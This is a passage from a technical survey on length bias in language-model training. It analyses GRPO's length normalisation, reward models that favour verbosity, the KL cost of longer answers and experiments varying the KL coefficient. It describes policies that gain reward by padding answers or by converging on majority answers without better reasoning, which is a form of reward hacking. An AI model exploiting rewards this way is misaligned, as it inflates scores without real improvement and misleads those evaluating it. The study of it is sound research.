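GRPO has a length bias caused by a flaw in the algorithm. For each question, GRPO samples a group of answers and computes each one's advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage but then divides the answer's total contribution by its length. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen et al., 2025) showed that this division should not be there.

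If two wrong answers each have an advantage of −1, and one has 100 tokens and the other 1,000, dividing by length gives each token a penalty of 0.01 in the short answer and 0.001 in the long one. The policy learns to avoid short wrong answers more strongly than long ones. It also learns to favor short correct answers more strongly than long ones. Over time, wrong answers should get longer and correct ones shorter.

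Measurements are consistent with this bias, at least for wrong answers. *RL in Name Only?* (2025), a critique of how researchers apply reinforcement learning to language models, found that a method with the same bias produced longer outputs when trained on both correct and incorrect answers than when trained on correct ones alone. *R²PO* (2026) measured lengths on 100 grade-school math questions after a short GRPO run. Wrong answers had grown from 281 to 295 tokens, while correct ones had stayed at 212. The change is small and comes from a small sample, but it is in the expected direction.

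Liu and colleagues removed the divisions by length and by standard deviation and called the result Dr. GRPO. They compared it with GRPO by training a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on competition math problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Under GRPO, answers kept getting longer even after the reward had nearly stopped improving. Dr. GRPO prevented this growth and made wrong answers on five math benchmarks much shorter, without hurting reasoning performance. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) also suggests that the correction mostly affects length. It compared training on only correct answers with training on only wrong ones and found the same pattern in performance under the original and the corrected loss.

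The problem predates GRPO. The mathematical definition of PPO does not include division by length, but all five popular open-source implementations that Liu and colleagues examined divide by it. They suspect that programmers carried the division over from pretraining, where it is harmless because every sequence has the same length. One of the five is TRL, the Hugging Face library that Singhal and colleagues used for their PPO runs, so the flaw may have contributed to the growth they measured if their version had it. It is unlikely to be the main cause, because answers did not grow when they trained against a reward model for harmlessness.

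In Korbak and colleagues' terms, dividing by length distorts how training approximates the target distribution, but not the target itself. Correcting that distortion therefore doesn't fix a reward that favors length.

### Why reasoning traces grow

Reasoning models write out their working before they give a final answer, and this working also tends to get longer during training. The best-known case is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained from a base model with reinforcement learning and no supervised fine-tuning. Its responses grew steadily longer, and many researchers took this as a sign that it was learning to reason.

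In training with a rule-based reward, a program usually checks the final answer. A correct solution earns the same reward whether it takes 200 tokens or 2,000, so the reward itself does not favor length. In RLHF, the reward model scores the entire answer, and extra text can raise the score directly. Liu and colleagues also left out the KL penalty used in RLHF, reasoning that a rule-based checker, unlike a learned reward model, stays accurate however far the policy moves.

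Longer traces can therefore earn more reward only by leading to correct answers more often. Some of the growth probably does improve accuracy, since length and reward still rose together under Dr. GRPO, but some does not. According to *RL in Name Only?*, wrong answers account for a disproportionate share of the extra length that researchers interpret as learning to reason. Liu and colleagues found that self-reflection appears more often in DeepSeek-R1-Zero's responses than in its base model's, but is not necessarily associated with higher accuracy.

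Training with GRPO against a learned reward model can combine both causes. The long answers in *Writing-Zero*, for example, might come from the reward model, from GRPO's division by length, or from both, and the published lengths are not enough to determine which.

### Newer reward models can penalize verbosity

The strong correlations at the start of this section come from 2023 reward models. *One Bias After Another* tested four recent reward models and an older one based on DeBERTa, a small language model, on grade-school math. For each question, Llama 3.1 8B wrote a correct solution and an incorrect one of similar length, averaging 171 and 184 words. It then rewrote the correct solution more verbosely, which raised the average to 477 words. A good reward model should score the correct solution above the incorrect one equally often, whether the correct one is the original or the verbose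 version.

| How often the correct solution scored higher | Concise version | Verbose version |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |

The older model could not tell correct solutions from incorrect ones when their lengths were similar, and it did well on the verbose versions only because it scored long answers higher. All four recent models did worse when the correct solution was verbose, by 7.5 to 25 points. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and *One Bias After Another* concludes that this can overcorrect. Some of the drop may be justified, because an 8-billion-parameter model can introduce errors when it rewrites a solution to nearly three times its length, and because padding adds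 little value in math.

The same paper found rank correlations of 0.27 to 0.37 between length and score for three of the recent models, which seems to conflict with these results. But those figures pool answers to different prompts, and some prompts may call for answers that are both longer and easier to score highly. Among 64 answers to the same prompt, the correlation averaged only 0.10 in absolute value across the five models on general instructions, and 0.08 on math. The 2023 figures of 0.55 to 0.72 also compare answers to the same prompt. Different models wrote the answers, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that the best current reward models depend on length far less than the ones Singhal and colleagues studied. A policy whose answers grow longer under one of the current models may be gaining reward from the content of the extra text.

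### When people want longer answers

People often prefer more detail, and a reward model that didn't account for this would mispredict their preferences. In the comparison of concise and detailed GPT-4 answers described earlier, human judges favored the detailed ones even against references of similar length.

Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, argue that the value of length depends on the question. For example, a request to explain something as if to a five-year-old calls for a fuller answer than a question about what makes garlic spicy, which calls for a direct one. In answers from Reddit forums on academia, cooking, baking and legal advice, they found that the correlation between human ratings and length varied by forum.

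Bu and colleagues also trained an ordinary reward model on WebGPT, starting from a different language model than Singhal and colleagues had used. Its rankings matched the labelers' preferences on 62.2% of pairs, and its scores had a rank correlation of 0.51 with length. They divided the pairs into "length-sensitive" and "length-neutral". The model ranked 19% of the length-sensitive pairs wrongly and 64% of the length-neutral pairs, which is worse than guessing. The names are somewhat misleading, because the pairs were sorted by the relative lengths of the preferred and rejected answers, not by the kind of question. The failure rates therefore show mainly that the model often scored the longer answer higher when labelers had not preferred it.

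Two established methods for removing the reward model's dependence on length brought the correlation close to zero, but agreement with the labelers fell to 59.1% and 57.9%. Some of what the ordinary model had learned from length evidently reflected what people wanted. When Bu and colleagues let the reward model weight length according to the prompt, agreement rose to 63.2%. This one-point gain over the ordinary model fits their argument but is too small to prove it.

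Even a real preference for detail can lead to answers that are too long. Labelers choose between the answers they are shown, and in HH these differed in length by only about four tokens on average. Their choices provide some evidence that 80 tokens are better than 76, but hardly any about answers twice that length, which Park and colleagues' models went on to produce.

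## Why does added length cost so little KL?

Added length increases KL only a little because long answers are not very improbable under the reference policy. It already writes some, and the trained policy can write more of them just by stopping later. We can estimate the increase in KL with a simple model of the stopping decision. The calculations are illustrative, though some use measured lengths and rewards.

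### Changing only when to stop

A language model ends an answer by producing an end-of-sequence token, which has some probability at every position. *Cliff* (2026), a paper on rewarding the correct part of a flawed solution, treats this probability as what controls answer length. Suppose the reference policy stops after each token with a fixed probability h, so its answers average 1/h tokens. The trained policy stops with probability h/k but, when it continues, chooses the next token exactly as the reference does. Its answers are then k times as long on average.

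The words themselves then add nothing to the KL divergence, and only the decisions to stop or continue count. Each decision to continue is slightly more probable than before and adds about h − h/k nats. An answer contains about k/h such decisions, so together they add about k − 1 nats. The one decision to stop is k times less probable than before, which subtracts ln k. The total is

KL ≈ k − 1 − ln k.

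The starting length cancels out, as long as answers are at least a few dozen tokens long.

| Average length compared with the reference | Cost in nats |
|---|---|
| Half | 0.19 |
| Double | 0.31 |
| Three times | 0.90 |
| Four times | 1.61 |
| Ten times | 6.70 |

Going from 200 to 400 tokens thus adds 0.31 nats of KL for the whole answer, or less than 0.001 nats per token. By comparison, Ziegler and colleagues' KL target for happy continuations was equivalent to 0.42 nats per token.

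Making a rare behavior common adds much more KL than making answers longer. If the reference policy uses some phrase in one answer out of a million, raising that to half of all answers adds about 6.2 nats. The same KL would allow answers more than nine times as long.

*Don't Peek at the Answer* (Ye, Zhang et al., 2026) uses similar reasoning to explain a failure in training on math problems without an answer key. The reward goes to solutions whose final answer matches the most common one among the policy's own samples. Changing the reasoning would increase KL at many tokens, while changing only the final answer increases it at a few, so the policy can make its answers agree with little added KL and without reasoning any better. In the paper's experiments, accuracy rose and then dropped sharply as the policy converged on the same final answer for whole batches of different problems. Postponing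 the end of a response adds little KL for a slightly different reason, since it changes the decision to stop at every position, but only by a tiny amount each time.

Training can also find this change easily. Ye and colleagues point out that all prompts share the output layer's bias for each token, so raising a token's bias for one prompt raises its probability for all of them. Similarly, lowering the end-of-sequence token's bias by 0.69 roughly halves the probability of stopping at each position, whatever the prompt.

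*Cliff* offers a way to estimate how strongly GRPO pushes toward longer answers. An answer of T tokens contains T − 1 decisions to continue and one to stop, and GRPO gives each decision the answer's advantage A. Since the advantages in a group sum to zero, the net push is the sum of A·T over the group. When a program checks the answers, this sum is positive only if correct answers are longer on average than incorrect ones. With a learned reward, the sum equals the group size times the standard deviation of length times the correlation between reward and length. Singhal and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.72 among answers to the same WebGPT question. They used PPO, which calculates advantages differently, but with a correlation that strong, PPO should also favor longer answers.

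### The longest of eight samples

Best-of-n sampling gives a bound on the KL needed for longer answers, without assuming anything about how the reference policy ends its answers. It draws n answers from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest score. If the score is length, this produces longer answers without any training.

To find the KL divergence, rank all possible answers by score and let u be the fraction that score below a given answer. For a single random sample, u is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of n samples it has the density n·u^(n−1). The divergence is the average of the logarithm of that density, which works out to

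ln n − (n − 1)/n.

The standard formula for the KL divergence between best-of-n sampling and the original model is ln n − (n − 1)/n, which gives 1.20 nats for n = 8. Researchers long treated this formula as exact, but *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that it is only an upper bound. For example, if a model has two equally likely answers, the divergence can't exceed ln 2 for any n, because ln 2 is the divergence when the better answer is always chosen. The formula is nearly exact when the n samples are unlikely to include the same answer twice, as with long free-form text. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) derived the same bound in a different way.

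Singhal and colleagues' longest-of-8 baseline therefore adds at most 1.20 nats of KL. On RLCD, it raised the average length from 59 to 117 tokens, so length can about double there within that bound. At β = 0.04, the KL penalty would be at most 0.05 points of reward, while PPO raised the RLCD reward by 1.1 points.

Length grows less on the other two datasets for the same KL divergence, from 100 to 141 tokens on WebGPT and from 203 to 249 on Stack, where the 256-token limit left little room for growth. If stopping were equally likely after every token, the longest of eight answers would average 2.7 times the mean. The actual ratios were 2.0 on RLCD and 1.4 on WebGPT, so lengths vary less than this model assumes. This makes sense because a language model seldom stops mid-sentence and usually stops once it has answered the question.

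A gamma distribution can represent the narrower spread. If the standard deviation of length is the mean divided by √m, making answers k times as long adds m·(k − 1 − ln k) nats of KL, and m = 1 is the simple model. The RLCD ratio corresponds to an m of about 3 and the WebGPT ratio to about 14, so doubling the length would add roughly 0.9 nats on RLCD and 4.3 on WebGPT. These estimates are rough because each rests on a single ratio. They may also be too high, because Singhal and colleagues excluded the least likely tokens when sampling, which tends to make lengths more uniform. Still, the simple model probably understates the KL on WebGPT by a wide margin.

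Even at the higher KL figure, the penalty is small compared with the reward gain. Going from 100 to 230 tokens, as PPO did on WebGPT, would add about 6.5 nats of KL. At β = 0.04, the penalty would be 0.26 points of reward, while the reward rose by 0.70.

### When every token earns a reward

How far a policy should go depends on what the extra length earns. Suppose that the reward rises by a for every token and depends on nothing else. By the closed-form optimum, the best policy multiplies the reference probability of a T-token answer by exp(aT/β) and then normalizes. In the simple model, it still stops with a constant probability after each token, but that probability is now

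h* = 1 − (1 − h)·exp(a/β).

If the reference averages 100 tokens, then h = 0.01. With a/β = 0.005 the optimal length is about 200 tokens, and with a/β = 0.009 it is about 950. When a/β reaches −ln(1 − h), which is just above 0.01, the stopping probability reaches zero and no finite optimum exists.

The threshold is the reward per token that exactly offsets the KL penalty for continuing. A policy that never stops adds −ln(1 − h) nats of KL with every token, because the reference would have continued with probability 1 − h. This amount is the same for every token, so if each token adds more than β times this amount to the reward, the policy always does better by continuing than by stopping.

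A reward for brevity has no such threshold, since a negative a always leads to a finite length. *DRPO* (2025), a method for more efficient reasoning, uses the same closed form with a length reward, but applies it only to correct answers. Halving the length also adds little KL, at 0.19 nats. The penalty therefore does little to limit length changes in either direction, so the reward largely determines whether answers grow or shrink.

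Singhal and colleagues' WebGPT runs allow a rough test of the simple model. In the main run, at β = 0.04, the average reward rose from −0.45 to 0.25 while the length rose from 100 to 230 tokens, a gain of about 0.0054 per token. Dividing by β gives an a/β of 0.13. They also trained at β = 0.12, for which the same reward per token gives 0.045. Both values are well above the threshold of 0.01, so the simple model predicts that answers grow until they hit the length limit. That limit was 256 tokens when the trained models were tested, so the predicted average lengths are 255 tokens at β = 0.04 and 250 at β = 0.12. The observed averages were 230 and 120.

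The first prediction is fairly close. PPO training on WebGPT used a limit of 156 tokens, so the average answer in testing was longer than any answer the policy could have been rewarded for. The policy had apparently learned to delay stopping in general rather than stop at a particular length. The second prediction is wrong by a factor of two.

### Why growth stops earlier than predicted

Part of the error comes from the assumption about stopping. With the narrower spread estimated for WebGPT, the threshold for a/β rises from 0.01 to 0.14. At β = 0.04, a/β is 0.13, just below the threshold, but the optimal length is still far beyond the limit. At β = 0.12, the optimum is about 147 tokens, much closer to the observed 120. At this higher coefficient, the 6.5 nats needed to reach 230 tokens would add a penalty of 0.78, more than the 0.70 gained in reward. This agreement is weak evidence, because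 the threshold depends on how often the reference policy writes very long answers, and the longest of eight samples tells us little about that.

The model also assumes that training changes only where the policy ends its answers, but in practice it changes the choice of words too. The KL divergence of an answer is a sum over its tokens, so these wording changes add KL with every extra token and implicitly penalize length. If they add c nats per token on average, a longer answer improves the objective only while a/β exceeds c by more than the KL added by continuing instead of stopping. In the simple model, a c of 0.125 would be enough to halt growth at β = 0.04, and a c of 0.035 would be enough at β = 0.12. If the wording changes added 0.05 nats per token, answers would therefore keep getting longer at the lower coefficient but stop growing at the higher one.

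The exact optimum could avoid much of this extra KL by changing its wording only where that raised the reward enough and otherwise writing as the reference does. A trained network is less able to change its wording selectively because it uses the same weights at every position. If training makes its style more descriptive, the change will tend to appear throughout the answer. The extra KL therefore probably affects actual training runs more than the target distribution they are supposed to approach.

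Reward also levels off among longer answers, according to *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*. For this alone to stop growth in the simple model, an extra token would have to add less than 0.0004 to the reward at β = 0.04, or less than 0.0012 at β = 0.12. The average on WebGPT was 0.0054, so the slope would have to fall by more than 90% in the first case and more than 75% in the second.

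Finally, PPO may not have reached the optimum, since the runs lasted only 150 to 200 steps. Singhal and colleagues tried up to 400 steps and generally saw no further gain in reward or win rate, which suggests that longer training wouldn't have helped much at their standard setting. However, training didn't converge with KL coefficients above 0.12, so the run at 0.12 may have been close to not converging either. KL usually fell in the second half of training, which they attribute to the penalty pulling the policy back after it had learned to earn reward, so some of the early changes in wording were evidently unnecessary.

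The published averages are not enough to distinguish between these explanations. That would require separate KL figures for the end-of-sequence decision and the wording, along with the reward at each length.

### Penalties that don't tax length

The implicit tax exists only if the training algorithm actually penalizes the summed KL, and many implementations don't. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, write the gradient of the summed KL as

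E[Σ_t ∇KL_t + (Σ_t KL_t)·∇log π(y|x)],

where KL_t is the estimate at token t. The first term pulls the policy's choice at each position toward the reference. The second makes whole answers less probable in proportion to their total KL. Long answers tend to have a higher total, so the tax on length comes from the second term.

Standard RLHF with PPO subtracts the penalty from the reward, which supplies the second term. With the usual estimator, the log-probability ratio, the first term averages to zero, so the second term alone gives the correct gradient. GRPO instead adds the penalty to the loss, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) explains, and automatic differentiation then supplies only the first term. The penalty still pulls the policy toward the reference's stopping probability at each position, but nothing discourages the policy from continuing into positions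 where it will incur more KL.

Another mistake is to put the plain log-probability ratio in the loss, which removes the penalty altogether because the gradient of that term averages to zero. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) reports that an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model trained on math this way reached a given reward at a higher KL than with the other versions, whatever the value of β. A published coefficient alone therefore doesn't show how strongly a run penalized length, or whether it did so at all.

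Shah and colleagues recommend subtracting the log-probability ratio from the reward. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model at β = 0.05, this gave higher accuracy than GRPO's usual version, with average relative gains of 6% on math and 19% on science questions outside the training domain. These results don't test the effect on length, which follows from the gradient formula.

Some developers average the KL over tokens instead of summing it, so that the penalty doesn't automatically grow with length. *Distill Where the Student Goes* (2026) does this to train models that answer questions in one language from documents in another, with a larger teacher model in place of the usual reference policy. It argues that a summed penalty can wrongly favor short answers, because a fixed β on the sum is equivalent to a weight of β·T on the average KL of a T-token answer. However, the closed-form optimum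 applies only to the summed KL.

In the stopping model, averaging the KL over tokens makes the length problem worse. A policy that never stops has an average KL of only −ln(1 − h), about 0.01 nats for a 100-token reference, however long it continues. The penalty is therefore bounded while the reward keeps growing, so no finite length is optimal for any positive reward per token. Padding can also lower an averaged penalty. If 100 tokens contribute 0.1 nats each, adding 100 more that follow the reference exactly leaves the sum at 10 nats but halves the average.

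*Distill Where the Student Goes* avoids that last incentive by putting the penalty in the loss and leaving out the second term of the gradient. But its KL penalty then does little to restrain length, and the reward in its experiments includes a separate length penalty to discourage runaway outputs.

Averaging over tokens also changes the scale of β. The *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) lists a coefficient of 5.0 for preference training with length-normalized objectives, including a version of DPO. For a 200-token answer, 5.0 times the average equals 0.025 times the sum, which is slightly weaker than Singhal and colleagues' 0.04, even though the coefficient is 125 times as large.

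In DPO, averaging removes the dependence on length described in the previous section, but Lu and colleagues found that it also smooths out differences between individual tokens. They restored the averaged margin's scale by multiplying it by the mean length of the two answers, but they preferred their sampling method, SamPO.

Averaging can even push answers toward stopping too soon. In *REFA*, Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues (2024) studied methods that score an answer by its average log-probability per token, with no reference policy. Language models tend to be more certain about each token in longer answers, as the researchers observed in two 7- and 8-billion-parameter models. Training can therefore lower a rejected answer's score by making the answer end earlier, without teaching the model what was wrong with it. Their remedy penalizes the probability of the end-of-sequence token in proportion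 to how far an answer falls short of a target length, by default the length of the longest answer to the same prompt.

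## Does a stronger KL penalty stop the growth?

Extra length adds little KL, but a large enough β should still make the penalty for it exceed the gain in reward. Singhal and colleagues tested this by tripling β from 0.04 to 0.12 in their PPO runs. Answers became much shorter on only one of the three datasets.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length of SFT answers, in tokens | 100 | 203 | 59 |
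| Average length at β = 0.04 and β = 0.12 | 230 → 120 | 257 → 250 | 94 → 97 |
| Average reward of SFT answers | −0.45 | 0.05 | 4.40 |
| Average reward at β = 0.04 and β = 0.12 | 0.25 → −0.06 | 0.74 → 0.30 | 5.50 → 5.20 |
| Win rate of the β = 0.12 policy against the β = 0.04 policy | 45% | 45% | 43% |
| Win rate of the SFT model against the β = 0.04 policy | 42% | 42% | 37% |
| Share of the reward gain not due to length | 2.0% → 15.1% | 53.4% → 56.5% | 27.2% → 19.1% |

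On WebGPT, the stronger penalty removed 110 of the 130 tokens that PPO had added, but it removed none on RLCD. Stack answers became only 7 tokens shorter, though both averages are so close to the 256-token limit that the limit may hide a larger difference.

The reward gain shrank on all three datasets, by 44% on WebGPT, 64% on Stack and 27% on RLCD. The simulated annotators also preferred the β = 0.04 policies. Against those policies, the β = 0.12 policies scored only 3 to 6 points higher than the SFT model did, so they kept little of the improvement from RLHF.

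On WebGPT, the non-length share rose from 2.0% to 15.1% because the gain from length fell from 0.80 to 0.17. The non-length gain only rose from 0.02 to 0.03. On RLCD, the gain from length fell by less than a third, from 0.69 to 0.49, while the non-length gain fell by about half, from 0.25 to 0.12. Each figure comes from a single run, and the bucket method has the weaknesses described earlier. Still, nothing here suggests that a stronger penalty redirects training toward other improvements. Singhal and colleagues tried several changes to PPO and concluded that length accounted for a similar proportion of the gain in all of them.

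### Larger searches with PPO

Two values of β are too few to show whether the penalty improves the trade-off between length and quality or only moves the policy along it. In *ODIN*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) ran a much larger search, using PPO to train Vicuna-7B, a chat model whose answers averaged 220 tokens. They combined four values of β between 0.0025 and 0.02 with different learning rates, batch sizes and clipping thresholds. GPT-4 compared the trained models' answers with the original Vicuna's on 300 open-ended prompts. Because GPT-4 tends to favor longer answers, Chen and colleagues looked at the best score each setting achieved at a given length.

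Larger values of β prevented excessive length, but they also pulled the policy back toward the SFT model and lowered its score. When Chen and colleagues clipped the reward, treating any score above a threshold c as c, increasing β had only a marginal effect near the SFT model's length. This is likely because lengthening an answer already at the threshold doesn't increase its reward, so there is less growth for the KL penalty to restrain.

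They also trained policies with ReMax, a simpler reinforcement learning algorithm. Their initial values of β mostly gave answers longer than 225 tokens, so they added values from 0.005 to 0.0095, in steps of 0.0005, to get a wider range of lengths.

None of the other settings reliably improved the trade-off:

- **PPO's own clipping threshold** limits how much a single update can gain by changing an answer's probability. A tighter threshold raised the best scores by about 2.5 points, but the pattern disappeared once the reward was also clipped.
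- **Reusing answers from an older version of the policy** should reduce the chance of sampling answers that exploit the reward. It made long answers more likely instead.
- **Reward clipping** improved scores near the SFT model's length at some thresholds, but with ReMax a threshold of 1 hindered learning.

Chen and colleagues could not find a simple rule for choosing these settings together.

The values of β in *ODIN* are all lower than the 0.04 that Singhal and colleagues used, but the penalty was not necessarily weaker. The optimal policy depends on r/β, so β has meaning only relative to the scale of the reward. Singhal and colleagues also tried subtracting a running average from the reward and dividing the result by its running standard deviation. For the optimal policy, dividing the reward by a number is the same as multiplying β by it. On WebGPT, the rescaled reward led to 128 tokens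 and an average reward of −0.05, almost the same results as tripling β. On RLCD, it shortened answers to 82 tokens, which tripling β had not done, but it also cut the average reward to 5.00.

### KL and length in DPO

DPO has no explicit KL penalty during training, but its β is the weight on the KL penalty in the objective that DPO is derived from. Park and colleagues trained models on the HH dialogues and the Reddit summaries at β = 0.05, 0.1 and 0.5, and average length fell as β rose.

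They then added a penalty of α per token to the objective, which let them change length separately from β. With this penalty, models trained at low β wrote answers about as long as those from standard DPO at β = 0.5. These models had moved further from the reference policy but had higher win rates, by close to 20% on HH and 15% on the summaries. Holding length down with a large β had therefore also suppressed changes that GPT-4, the judge, preferred.

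Another comparison covered two epochs of training on HH with β fixed at 0.1. The run with a length penalty ended with a higher win rate than standard DPO, at less than 40% of the KL and almost half the length. Its win rate improved steadily, whereas standard DPO's peaked within the first tenth of an epoch.

Park and colleagues found only a weak correlation between KL and length across their runs. This is partly because the length penalty, which changes length directly, varied between runs. KL and length are probably more closely correlated in standard DPO. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested seven values of β in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* and found that β clearly affected the KL at the end of training. Still, Park and colleagues' comparisons show that response length can differ considerably at the same KL.

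Answers can even be shorter with no reference policy. In *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO*, Ahrabian, Lin and colleagues (2024) trained Phi-3 Medium on preference data about safety and helpfulness, using DPO, LN-DPO and SimPO. They searched over five values of β for DPO and comparable settings for the other two. LN-DPO divides each answer's log ratio by the answer's length. SimPO leaves out the reference policy and scores answers by their average log-probability per token.

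| Best run of each method | Average length in tokens | KL from the SFT model |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 120 | 55 |
| LN-DPO | 101 | 41 |
| SimPO | 92 | 44 |

All three reached similar quality according to a separate reward model. SimPO produced the shortest answers and stayed closer to the SFT model than DPO did, although its objective doesn't require this. These are the best runs from a large search. The ranking by KL changed when Ahrabian and colleagues included weaker runs, partly because many DPO runs had barely learned anything. Even so, how an objective treats length can matter more than whether it includes a reference policy.

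### Training without a KL penalty

When Singhal and colleagues trained with their length-only reward, removing the KL penalty (β = 0) made answers longer and lowered win rates on WebGPT and RLCD. The 3-point drop on WebGPT is within sampling error, but the 13-point drop on RLCD is not.

The training limit helps explain the extra length. PPO cut answers off at 156 tokens, which was also the target on WebGPT, so a WebGPT answer that never ended received the full reward. On RLCD the target was 120 tokens, and a cut-off answer still received 0.70, while an answer of the SFT model's average length received 0.49. When the limit was raised to 256 tokens in testing, the policies trained without a KL penalty overshot their targets. The penalty apparently preserved some of the SFT model's tendency to end its answers. It therefore affected where the answers ended and also, as Singhal and colleagues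 suggest, what the policy added to them.

*MT-R1-Zero* (Feng, Cao and colleagues, 2025) found that the penalty can restrain length without reducing quality. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model was trained with GRPO to write out its reasoning and then translate between English and Chinese. The reward combined a learned measure of translation quality with a format check. Three repeated experiments compared a penalty of β = 0.01 with no penalty (β = 0). Without the penalty, responses got shorter at first and then gradually longer. Most of the improvement in translation came before step 400, ahead of the main increase in length, and the penalty did not prevent that improvement.

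The longer reasoning seems to have helped little. Feng and colleagues trained one model to translate without reasoning, and it scored 69.6 on English-to-Chinese translation, against 69.4 for the model that reasoned. The reward measured only translation quality, so extra reasoning could not raise it directly. In the WebGPT runs, by contrast, longer answers earned more reward. A KL penalty can prevent growth with little loss of reward if the reward does not favor length, but preventing growth lowers the reward if it does.

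Feng and colleagues nevertheless used β = 0 for their main models, because the penalty restricted exploration of different response lengths. The runs discussed earlier from Liu and colleagues and *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* also had no effective KL penalty.

Removing the KL penalty doesn't always lengthen answers. In *Self-Aligned Reward*, Han, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on math with the corrected version of GRPO and three rewards. One checked only whether the final answer was correct, another added a length penalty, and the third added a "self-aligned" reward, which is higher when the question makes the model's answer much more predictable and tends to favor concise answers.

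| Average length and accuracy on five math benchmarks | With the KL penalty | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 763 tokens, 53.4% | 779 tokens, 54.0% |
| Correctness and a length penalty | 572 tokens, 52.6% | 634 tokens, 52.8% |
| Correctness and the self-aligned reward | 602 tokens, 54.1% | 560 tokens, 53.3% |

Han and colleagues attribute the different directions to which part of the reward dominates. Removing the KL penalty makes answers longer and slightly more accurate where correctness dominates, but shorter and slightly less accurate where the self-aligned reward does. In the run with a length penalty, answers became longer on the three harder benchmarks, by 176 tokens on the hardest, and slightly shorter on the two easier ones. This is consistent with the policy gaining accuracy where longer reasoning helps, though most of these differences are small.

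The training data can matter as much as the penalty. In *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model's responses became much shorter when it trained on one dataset of problems, but grew longer when a second dataset of math problems was added. The paper also attributes changes in length to the loss function. If responses grow at β = 0, the missing KL penalty is therefore not necessarily the cause. The runs by Feng and colleagues and by Han and colleagues are more informative because each can be compared with a matching run that used the penalty.

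Removing the penalty can also destabilize training. In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), GRPO collapsed without its KL term when the reward was sparse and came only at the end, and errors increased as training went on. That KL term mainly kept updates stable, and it measured the distance from the policy that had generated the latest samples, not from a fixed reference policy. Another reason coefficients are difficult to compare across algorithms is that GRPO's usual estimate of the KL omits a weight needed when the samples come from an older policy, according to *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (2025).

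### Amount and composition

β mainly controls how much optimization takes place. It can also change how much of the gain comes from length, but a stronger penalty does not reliably reduce that share.

A simple case shows why. Suppose that the rewards of the reference policy's answers to a prompt follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s. The optimal policy then raises the average reward by s²/β, and its KL is s²/(2β²), so the gain is s·√(2·KL). In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) trained policies against an imperfect reward model and used a second, "gold-standard" reward model in place of human judgment. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), the gold reward in their experiments likewise rose roughly with the square root of the KL at first, but fell beyond some point.

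Suppose the reward is the sum of two independent, normally distributed parts, one for length and one for everything else. The gain in each part is then proportional to its variance. Tripling β cuts both gains to a third, so their ratio stays the same.

Real rewards are less regular, but a similar result holds whenever the penalty is strong enough to keep the policy close to the reference. Length's share of the gain then approaches the share of the reward's variance that length explains among the reference policy's own answers. If the relationship is linear, this share of the variance equals the squared correlation between length and reward. Singhal and colleagues' correlations of 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67 give shares of about 52% on WebGPT, 30% on Stack and 45% on RLCD. The measured shares at β = 0.12 were 85%, 44% and 81%. These estimates are rough, partly because the bucket method mixes prompts,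 but they suggest that much of the gain would still come from length even under a very strong penalty.

Under weaker penalties, the share changes because the two parts of the reward respond differently. For example, suppose the reference policy in the previous section's simple stopping model averages 100 tokens, and half of the answers are correct, whatever their length. The reward is 0.001 per token, plus 0.2 if the answer is correct.

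| β | Average length | Correct answers | Share of the gain due to length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | 100 | 50% | about 50% |
| 1 | 111 | 55% | 52% |
| 0.2 | 199 | 73% | 68% |
| 0.12 | 583 | 84% | 88% |

Length accounts for a larger share of the gain as the penalty weakens, because correctness cannot exceed 100% while length can keep growing. In the WebGPT runs, length accounted for 85% of the gain at β = 0.12 and 98% at the weaker penalty of β = 0.04. This share can fall instead if the reward for length levels off first or answers reach a length limit. On RLCD, it was 81% under the stronger penalty and 73% under the weaker one.

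A model may also learn to use length before it learns harder features, in which case a tight KL penalty favors length. Rafailov and colleagues (2024) found some evidence for this in experiments with DPO. They measured how well length predicted the implicit reward on answers that the trained policies wrote. Length explained more of the variance in smaller models, and more at every model size when the KL was lower. They hypothesize that a model with limited capacity or a small KL budget relies more on simple features.

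This result is unlikely to come from the effect described earlier, where the implicit reward tends to rise with length on a policy's own answers even if training taught the policy nothing about length. When a policy stays closer to the reference, the average log ratio per token shrinks faster than its random variation, so length should predict the sum of the log ratios less well, not better. However, the implicit reward is not the same as the gain in measured quality, so this result does not directly give the share of improvement due to length.

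The same experiments compared standard DPO with the length-penalized version at different KL levels. At low KL, the length-penalized model had a lower win rate than standard DPO, as judged by GPT-4. Longer answers were evidently one of the easier ways to raise the win rate without moving far from the reference policy, and a tighter KL penalty does not prevent this.

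## How do evaluations separate length from quality?

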